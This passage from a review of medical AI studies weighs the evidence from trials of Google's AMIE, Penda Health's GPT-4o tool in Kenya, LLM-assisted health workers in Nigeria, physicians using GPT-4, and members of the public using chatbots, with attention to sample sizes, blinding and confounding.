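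The clinic, Healthcare Associates, belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and has about 40,000 patients. Every participant chatted with AMIE, so the study had no comparison group and can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care.

### A chat before the appointment

Every participant had already booked an urgent-care visit, an appointment at short notice for a new complaint. The study then went through these steps:

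1. Up to five days before the visit, the patient opens a text chat with AMIE on a laptop or desktop computer.
2. AMIE asks about the complaint and the patient's history.
3. AMIE summarises what the patient has told it and invites corrections.
4. It presents possible diagnoses and, if the patient asks, next steps to raise at the visit, with a disclaimer that these are only possibilities.
5. A hospital doctor who has watched the whole chat talks to the patient and corrects any errors.
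6. Research staff send the transcript and an AI-written summary to the clinician whom the patient will see, and the visit goes ahead as usual.
7. Eight weeks later, three internists who haven't seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and decide on the final diagnosis.

AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, covering tests, treatment and follow-up. Nobody at the clinic saw these plans, which the researchers kept for a later comparison. Senior doctors saw 62 of the 100 patients, residents saw 26 and nurse practitioners saw 12.

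Seven internists took turns supervising the chats. They watched by screen sharing, with their cameras and microphones off, and could stop a chat for four reasons: an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, serious distress caused by the conversation, potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment to review all the data and made no changes.

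### Who took part

The clinic's staff had already judged that none of these patients needed emergency care. Patients had to be adults with a single main complaint, registered at the clinic and on its online portal, with English listed as their primary language. They needed a computer because the supervision didn't work on a phone. The hospital's ethics board required the team to exclude patients known to be pregnant, and the team chose to exclude mental health complaints because Google had never tested AMIE on them.

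| Stage | Number | Losses before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent-care visits booked during the study | 1,452 | Ineligible, not recruited or unwilling |
| Patients who agreed by phone | 140 | 20 didn't complete the consent form, 6 missed the chat |
| Patients who started a chat | 114 | 7 had technical problems or departed from the protocol, 5 met system failures, 2 turned out to be ineligible |
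| Patients who finished a chat | 100 | 2 missed their appointment |
| Patients in the analysis | 98 | |

Brodeur and colleagues write that they enrolled about 10% of urgent-care visits, but that is the share of patients who agreed by phone. The 98 patients in the analysis are 6.7% of the visits. They were also younger than the clinic's usual patients. About half were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits. Supervisors said older patients often needed much longer with AMIE because they typed slowly, took many drugs and had complicated histories. So the people who were hardest for AMIE to interview were the least likely to take part, as in the studies with actors.

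Two of the 114 patients turned out to be ineligible because they had booked for one reason but wanted to discuss another, a pregnancy-related matter in one case and a mental health problem in the other. That is a small share, but a service that screened people by the complaint they gave when booking would keep letting such patients through, so it would need a way to recognise them during the chat.

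### No stopped chats

No supervisor stopped a chat, but Brodeur and colleagues describe three smaller interventions in the preprint. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient didn't have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for saying that an operation the patient had already had was still to come.

The count of chats that supervisors corrected or added to is higher in the peer-reviewed *Lancet* version, which is the better source. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports as many as six such chats and one made-up statement. Six in 100 isn't frequent, though Yesil (2026) calls these additions frequent in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 13%, and the two additions about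 emergencies were the most important kind. Without a supervisor, no one would have raised these points with those patients until their appointments, perhaps several days later.

A count of zero is also less reassuring than it looks. If the true rate of chats that a supervisor would stop is p, then the chance of seeing none in n chats is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the data, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

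(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, 100 chats with no stops mean the true rate could be as high as about 3%. If the clinic had put all 1,452 urgent-care visits through AMIE, a 3% rate would have meant about 43 stopped chats. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 chats without a stop.

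The rule also assumes a constant rate, but the system changed halfway. After 50 chats, a shortage of computing power had made AMIE slow, so the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster but less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. Brodeur and colleagues expected little loss of quality, and they may have been right. Even so, the result is better read as zero events in each of two sets of 50 chats, and each set alone is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%.

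Whether a chat was stopped also depended on the supervisor's judgement. A supervisor who was going to speak to the patient a few minutes later had little reason to stop a chat over a mistake they could correct then. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful. Brodeur and colleagues point out that people are less likely to challenge a chatbot with things they have read online when they are being observed, and that such challenges can make a model's answers less safe.

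The study's biggest gap is emergencies. The clinic had screened them out and none of the participants was sent to emergency care, so the study tested AMIE on none. It therefore gives no upper limit on how often AMIE would miss an emergency such as a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The preprint states that AMIE has been trained to recommend emergency care where necessary, citing earlier studies with actors and simulated patients. But the Boston version had no medical fine-tuning, so it could have learned this only from its prompts and Gemini's general training.

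### How often AMIE found the diagnosis

AMIE listed the final diagnosis first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), in its top three for 73 (75%) and in its top seven for 88 (90%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 46% to 66% for first place and about 84% to 96% for the top seven.

The 90% figure is the one that has spread, and it isn't always reported accurately. Campbell (2026), in *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk*, writes that AMIE got the diagnosis right 90% of the time. In fact, the correct diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities 90% of the time, and a patient who reads such a list still doesn't know which condition they have. The share of cases in which AMIE's first diagnosis was correct is closer to what most people mean by getting it right. That share is far below the 91% that AMIE's video version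 reached with actors, although the patients, the model and the marking were all different.

The marking was fairly generous. Two internists compared AMIE's list with the final diagnosis and gave credit for suggestions that were very close but not exact. Both had also been on the three-person panel that decided the final diagnoses. The panel hadn't seen AMIE's output when it did so, which is an important safeguard, but the two internists knew the lists were AMIE's when they marked them. The results would have been more convincing if two other people had done the marking, with lists from other sources mixed in.

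A bigger problem is that the final diagnoses were a weak standard for judging accuracy. For 46 patients, a test such as a scan, blood test or culture confirmed the diagnosis. For the other 52, the diagnosis was presumptive, meaning that a clinician had made a judgement and no test had checked it. This is normal in primary care, where testing everyone with a cough would be wasteful.

Most of the diagnoses used to score AMIE came from clinicians who had been sent its transcript, including its list of possible diagnoses. Suppose AMIE tells a patient with a cough that viral bronchitis is the most likely cause. The clinician reads this, finds nothing to contradict it and writes "viral bronchitis" in the notes. The cough goes away, and when the panel reads the notes eight weeks later, it marks AMIE's answer as correct. The answer may well be right, but nobody has checked it. To some extent, the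 study measured whether clinicians agreed with a suggestion they had already seen.

AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for the presumptive diagnoses, as one would expect if its list had influenced the clinicians' diagnoses. But easy cases would produce the same pattern, since clinicians are less likely to order tests when the diagnosis is obvious. Brodeur and colleagues report that accuracy remained high for the 46 confirmed cases and that the difference between the groups wasn't significant. The confirmed cases are the better evidence, though AMIE's list could still have influenced which tests the clinicians ordered.

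The team also looked at AMIE's internal notes, which record its possible diagnoses and their estimated probabilities after each message. AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on, whether or not its final list was correct. Neither its confidence nor the entropy of its list, a measure of how evenly it spread the probabilities, was associated with accuracy. This is disappointing because the best argument for letting such a system work with less supervision is that it could hand over the cases it is unsure about. In the exam experiments, disagreement among a model's repeated answers did identify the questions it was likely to get wrong. But AMIE's list omitted the diagnosis for only ten patients in the Boston study, so the study could easily have missed a real connection.

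### AMIE's plans against the clinicians'

Eight internists rated the lists of diagnoses and the management plans without being told their source. Three of them rated each patient's pair in random order, and the study used the median rating.

| What the raters judged | Result | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the list of diagnoses | No significant difference | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | No significant difference | 0.1 |
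| Safety of the plan | No significant difference | 1.0 |
| Practicality of the plan | Clinicians better | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | Clinicians better | 0.004 |

The result for appropriateness is less favourable to AMIE than it looks. The P value of 0.1 is not significant, but it includes a Bonferroni correction for the five comparisons. If the team made this correction in the common way, by multiplying each P value by five, the uncorrected value was about 0.02. That method would also explain the P value of exactly 1.0 for safety. The correction is proper, but this result isn't evidence that the plans were equally appropriate, and the study didn't set a margin for equivalence. Since the clinicians did better on practicality and cost, any real difference in appropriateness was probably in their favour too.

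It is unclear what a fair comparison would have been, because the clinicians saw the patient in person or by video and could read the medical record, while AMIE had only a text chat. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this is why AMIE kept more diagnoses open and proposed more tests, which made its plans less practical and more expensive. That is plausible, since a doctor who can press on a painful abdomen may be able to skip a scan. But it may not be the whole explanation, because a model can also recommend too many tests out of caution. The study did not test a version of AMIE with access to records, which would have separated the two explanations.

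The clinicians also had AMIE's transcript, so the study compared AMIE alone with clinicians who had AMIE's help, and it can't show how the clinicians would have done without it. They may have taken good ideas from AMIE's list, in which case their plans would be partly due to AMIE. They may also have been steered towards AMIE's diagnoses, which would make the two sets of lists more alike and lead to a finding of "no significant difference". It is unclear how many clinicians read the transcript. They returned surveys for 60 of the visits, and for 16 of these they hadn't had a chance to look at it.

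To stop raters recognising AMIE by its longer lists of possible diagnoses, the team cut the longer list for each patient to the length of the shorter one, usually the clinician's. This probably lowered AMIE's ratings, since the correct diagnosis was often further down its list, but it also kept raters from marking AMIE down for listing too many. The ratings apply only to the top of AMIE's list, not the full list that patients and clinicians saw.

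### Who judged, and how blind they were

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and about two-thirds of the 48 authors were affiliated with Google. Adam Rodman, one of the leaders on the hospital's side, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study and one of the two internists who marked AMIE's lists of diagnoses. All eight raters were co-authors, and some had supervised chats.

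The team took several steps to reduce the bias this could cause. It preregistered the study and its main outcomes. No rater judged a conversation they had supervised. Hospital staff removed identifying details from the transcripts before Google received them. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to put all the management plans into the same format, and checked 270 of the outputs by hand for changes in meaning.

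The study also tested its blinding, which few studies in this field do, by asking the raters to guess which output came from AMIE. The raters could decline, but they made a guess in 84% of cases, or about 82 of 98. They were right in 58, or about 71% of their guesses, which is very unlikely to be luck. Brodeur and colleagues report a figure closer to chance, 59% (95% confidence interval 49% to 69%), because they also count the cases where raters declined to guess.

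The blinding was therefore partial. Raters may have recognised AMIE's plans from the number of tests they contained, for instance, which formatting couldn't hide. This could have biased the ratings in either direction, since a rater who recognised the AI's plan might be harsher on it or, as a co-author of the study, kinder. The blinding was still better than in AMIE's video consultations with actors, where its synthetic voice revealed that it was an AI.

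### What patients and clinicians made of it

On a standard questionnaire, patients had a more positive attitude to AI after the chat than before it, and this lasted until after their appointment. They rated AMIE highly for politeness, listening and explaining. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy, though most would use it again.

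The patients' ratings were lower than those from actors in earlier AMIE studies, and the gap was most consistent for trust. Actors have less reason to worry about who will read the conversations, since their own medical details aren't at stake. The physicians who rated the conversations also gave higher marks than the patients did on all four criteria that both groups judged, including empathy. Actors and physicians are likely to rate a chatbot's manner more favorably than real patients would.

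Clinicians who had read the transcript or summary completed 44 surveys. They rated it helpful in preparing for the visit in 33 of these and somewhat harmful in one. In 57%, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, the ten clinicians with the most patients in the study compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student. They also thought patients arrived better prepared, which left more time for discussion. Some found it inefficient to review the same patient twice, because the transcript arrived outside the time they had set aside for preparation.

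Google presented the *Lancet* publication in Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. That conclusion goes well beyond what the study's design can support. The evidence comes mostly from interviews with ten clinicians and 20 patients, and there was no comparison group of patients who had ordinary visits. The team had planned to interview patients after their appointments, but so many dropped out that it began interviewing people straight after the chat, before they had seen a clinician.

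How much time AMIE saved is also uncertain. If it shortened some visits, that saving has to be weighed against the time a doctor spent on every chat, from start to finish, and on the conversation after it. This was the right way to run a first study, but in routine use AMIE could save time only if it were shown to be safe with much lighter supervision, which the Boston study didn't test.

### The randomised study with Included Health

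In February 2026, before publishing the Boston results, Google announced its next step, a randomized trial of its conversational AI in virtual care, where patients consult clinicians remotely. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) describes a plan to recruit consenting patients from across the country and randomly assign them to care that involves the AI or to standard practice. Google will run the trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider.

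The randomisation solves the main problem of the Boston study, provided that clinicians treating the comparison group never see the AI's output. Recruiting in many places should also bring in a wider mix of patients than one teaching hospital can. The trial can't cover care that needs a physical examination, which AMIE couldn't provide either.

The trial's announcement mentions patients' and clinicians' experience, safety and usefulness, but gives no number of participants and no primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. If clinicians working as usual missed a serious diagnosis in 1% of visits, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. A trial of a few hundred could show that patients liked the system or that visits were shorter, but it would add little evidence about missed diagnoses.

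When the trial was announced, it was still waiting for approval from an ethics board. In June 2026, Google reported that it had launched the study, and in August Palepu and Schaekermann described it as ongoing. So far, all completed randomised trials of language models in medical care have tested other systems, mostly general-purpose ones.

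## Trials in which clinicians and the public use a model

No randomised trial appears to have measured whether patients do better when their clinicians use Med-PaLM or Med-Gemini. Such trials are rare for any language model. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a 2026 trial in Kenya as one of the first in the world to test for better patient outcomes.

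Most of the trials so far used OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-4o. An error rate for GPT-4o is weak evidence about Med-Gemini, which was trained differently. Findings about people, such as how often clinicians follow wrong advice or which symptoms patients forget to mention, probably carry over better because they depend less on the model. GPT-4 and Med-Gemini may also differ little in medical knowledge, since GPT-4 with elaborate prompting scored within one percentage point of Med-Gemini on MedQA.

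### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of the patients. Penda has built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical records, and it runs in the background of each visit:

1. The officer fills in a field of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on.
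2. The software sends GPT-4o the record so far, without the patient's identity, along with Penda's instructions and a summary of the relevant guidelines.
3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.
4. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a possible danger, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing.

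Penda made several attempts to get the timing right. An earlier version ran when officers clicked a button, which they did in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians who did or did not have the tool. Ten authors worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. Independent physicians read the records and rated the visits for errors.

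| Kind of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to prevent one error | Implied error rate without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% |

The last column follows from the other two. Preventing one treatment error in every 13.9 visits means a drop of 7.2 percentage points, and if that is 13% of the original rate, the original rate was about 55%. At that rate, even a modest relative reduction prevents many errors, and Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda.

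However, the physicians judged written records, and AI Consult alerts clinicians to gaps in those records. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult in a cluster-randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

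The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a harm such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which patients' officers had the tool.

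### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the tool divided by the odds without it, was 1.08 from the raw counts but 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08) after adjustment. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 favours the tool.

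The likeliest reason is that the two groups of patients were spread unevenly over the clinics. The team randomised officers, not clinics, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to return whatever the officer does, the group with more patients at those clinics will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

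| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 21 of 700 (3.0%) | 12 of 300 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 2 of 300 (0.7%) | 7 of 700 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 23 of 1,000 (2.3%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

Patients of officers with the tool do better at each clinic but worse overall. A plausible but unconfirmed reason is that most of them attend the clinic with many failures; Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The trial's statistical model avoids the reversal by allowing each clinic its own underlying failure rate. It does the same for each officer, so one officer with many patients and many failures can't dominate the result.

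The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but the result is fragile because its direction changes with adjustment, and the interval includes the possibility of no effect. The tool also looked better at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method of comparison pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The tool would prevent an estimated five treatment failures per 1,000 patients at Penda, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient, so if the estimate is right, preventing one failure would cost about $8 in model fees. That would be good value, even though some of the failures would be return visits for symptoms that hadn't cleared up rather than emergencies.

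The trial was too small to establish this. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. A trial would need about 32,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2.0% to 1.5%, allowing, as they did, for the similarity between patients of the same officer. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still, and the team estimates that detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's leaders, said it would take about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

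### Why better notes did not mean better outcomes

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits from the trial. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. There are several reasons why these better ratings might not have shown up in patients' outcomes.

Many primary care complaints clear up on their own, so a better plan often makes no difference within two weeks. Treating high blood pressure might prevent a stroke years later, which a 14-day follow-up would miss. Some officers in the comparison group may also have learned from earlier versions of the tool, which Penda introduced in February 2024. In the 2025 study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers learned to avoid triggering the alerts.

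Officers also often didn't act on good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of GPT-4o's red alerts and rated the advice as follows:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Share of red alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 3.1% |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 1.1% |

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. It rated the advice neutral or worse in only 82 alerts, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned advice it had rated safe and appropriate. Ignoring good advice therefore seems to have been a greater risk than following bad advice.

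The 4.2% of alerts with unsafe or inappropriate advice still matter because red alerts are common. If 35% of visits trigger one, a network with 1,000 visits a day will see about 15 unsafe or inappropriate alerts daily. Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious harm to the tool but note that the trial could not rule out rare harms.

Another possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so a reviewer would see a more thorough note even if the officer had not thought any harder. The trial's more direct measures of care fit this explanation. Correct antibiotic use, unnecessary malaria drugs, new diagnoses of high blood pressure and referrals of malnourished children did not differ measurably between the groups, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. However, spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per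 patient, more than the model cost.

### Checking the plans against the patients in Nigeria

A physician who reads only the record can't see what the clinician missed or didn't write down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study designed to address this problem at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

Community health workers with three-year diplomas examined 660 patients and drafted a plan for each. A language model commented on the draft, and the worker then revised it. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment. The physician later rated both of the worker's plans without being told which one came after the model's advice. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

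In response to the advice, workers revised the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. Judges disagreed on whether the revised plans were better.

| Who judged | Result after the model's advice |
|---|---|
| Health workers | Better care for 95% of patients |
| Academic physicians reading the notes of 59 selected patients | Plans with an error fell by 15.8 points |
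| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | Plans with an error fell by 3.6 points, not significant |
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | Plans with an error fell by 0.9 points from 64.2%, not significant |

Like the Kenyan panel, the academic physicians worked from written notes and saw a clear improvement. The physicians who had met the same patients did not see one. This suggests that some of the improvement in the Kenyan notes may also have been in what was written and not in the care itself.

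But the on-site physicians were not necessarily right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the model prompted workers to address. The academics had more training and may have given proper weight to a long-term risk. Or the on-site physicians may have known that these patients had come about something else and were unlikely to keep up the treatment. The researchers also chose the 59 patients because their harm ratings were high or had changed sharply, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

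The laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, were mixed. The model's advice led workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the latter case, the model had recommended making sure the test was positive before treating, but the worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

Workers also added 27 anaemia tests on the model's advice, of which one (3.7%) was positive. About 11% of the patients in the researchers' broader screening had anaemia. The low yield could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that the advice directed tests to patients more likely to have anaemia. The advice did not significantly increase the share of patients who would have received the right treatment for any of the three conditions.

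Abaluck and colleagues then used GPT-5 to compare each recommendation with the on-site physician's plan. The model the workers used had suggested 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer. Following suggestions at random would have given 53%, so the workers filtered out very little of the unhelpful advice.

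The model's advice on tests improved when the researchers gave it the physician's own description of the patient, so incomplete notes were part of the problem. Still, it made more than one recommendation per patient that differed from the physician's plan. Some of those recommendations may have been good, because the physicians were not always correct. They ordered no test for about nine in ten of the patients who turned out to have anaemia.

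The workers knew their plans would not affect anyone's treatment. They would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so the results may understate what the model can do for the simpler cases that such workers usually handle alone.

### Doctors using GPT-4 on written cases

More training doesn't guarantee that a clinician will get more out of a model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. None of the cases had ever been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

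The physicians filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the whole grid.

| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual references | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 and usual references | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

Physicians who used GPT-4 scored an estimated 2 points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (interval 2 to 30). McDuff and colleagues similarly found that AMIE did better alone than the doctors who used it.

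The 92% score probably overstates GPT-4's advantage in diagnosis. Points on the grid depend on complete written reasoning, which a language model produces in seconds, while a doctor with about ten minutes per case may fill in some boxes only briefly. The researchers had also refined the prompt GPT-4 received when it worked alone. The physicians got no help with their prompts, and 29 of the 50 had used the chatbot less than once a month or never.

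Later trials found larger gains, but in the two that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors using the model still did not clearly beat the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, researchers gave 92 physicians five cases that tested decisions about what to do for a patient rather than diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium*. In *From Tool to Teammate*, researchers customised GPT-4 to collaborate with doctors, and it helped whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs.

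Training might help too. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on AI. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement by the Saudi university KAUST of a talk on this research, gives the gain in diagnostic accuracy as 27.5 points and attributes it to the course. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can show how much trained doctors gain from a model, but not how much the training contributed.

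### When the advice is wrong

In a second Pakistani trial, 44 physicians who had completed the same 20-hour AI course worked on six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. The researchers planted clinically significant mistakes in the suggestions given to half of them, while the other half received suggestions without errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model and that the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower, despite the training.

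KAUST gives the drop as 14 points "relative to unassisted physicians", but this seems to be a mistake. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, states that the comparison was with doctors who received error-free advice. The 14 points therefore combine any harm from flawed advice with any benefit from error-free advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

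A study of skin disease gives a better idea of both effects, though it wasn't a randomised trial. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested CORA, an assistant they built that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. In the study it ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it and could change their own answer.

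The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they used CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so here too the doctors did worse than the model.

How they responded depended strongly on the citations.

| Situation | Sources seemed to support CORA | Sources did not |
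|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Here, citations often let doctors check an answer, as intended. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors abandoned the right one in 15 of 23 cases. This is a concern for any system that cites guidelines, including MedGemma 2 and the version of AMIE that manages illness over several visits.

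The numbers are small, and the direction of cause is uncertain because a doctor whom CORA had already convinced may have been more inclined to see support in its sources. No group reconsidered the question without CORA, although a second look alone would probably not have produced a 12-point gain.

AI has helped doctors more reliably with narrow visual tasks, though the systems used are not language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI support for reading mammograms raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. Gains may be harder to achieve with language models because a doctor can look immediately at what is marked on a mammogram but has to weigh a suggested diagnosis against everything known about the patient.

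Sánchez also describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they got used to AI support and 22.4% afterwards. If the same happened with language models, a trial lasting a few months would miss the loss of skill.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

People without medical training may not know which facts matter. To find out how they manage, researchers at the University of Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people online a medical scenario written by doctors and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as visiting a family doctor or going to hospital. Reuters (2026) reports that the ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group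 used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Science News reports these results:

| Who answered | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | Over 56% |
| People using a model | Under 35% | About 44% |
| People using search engines | Over 40% | No worse than with a model |

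The control group was significantly better at naming the condition than the participants who used a model. The models alone nearly always named it, so most of their accuracy was lost when participants used them. The gap between the models alone and the participants using them was much smaller for choosing an action, where the models alone were wrong more than 40% of the time.

Two conversations about the same scenario show how information gets lost. The patient has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, the kind of bleed that the triage chatbot missed. Both participants told GPT-4o about a headache, sensitivity to light and a stiff neck. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to seek immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark, quiet room.

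To a layperson, "terrible" and "worst ever" mean much the same thing, but the description given to GPT-4o also left out the sudden onset, and without that it fits a migraine well. It did mention a stiff neck, which together with a severe headache should have prompted GPT-4o to ask how quickly the pain had started.

According to *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), GPT-4o told the second participant in the same exchange to take aspirin and stay at home. Aspirin slows clotting, so for someone with a bleed this would have been worse than rest alone.

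Participants also had trouble using the models' answers. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), the models often mixed good and bad recommendations, and users struggled to tell them apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis from the model.

Participants read about an illness rather than experiencing one. A person in sudden, severe pain might be more likely to mention how it began, or might be too distressed to type. The models date from 2024, and OpenAI argues that it has since fixed some of the problems. Google's *SymptomAI* study suggests that a chatbot can do better if it interviews the user systematically. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against using a model's score on complete case descriptions to predict how much it will help the public.

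### ChatGPT Health and the dispute over format

*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (Mount Sinai, 2026) describes an early 2026 test of ChatGPT Health's triage advice that used complete case descriptions. Clinicians wrote 60 scenarios, and three physicians agreed on the right level of urgency for each. The researchers collected 960 responses by presenting each scenario in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance.

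ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of emergencies in 51.6% of responses. It also recommended seeing a doctor to about 65% of patients who could have stayed at home. In one asthma scenario, it listed early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Its suicide crisis line banner appeared in only four of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts (Healthcare Brew, 2026) and was less reliable when the person described a specific plan.

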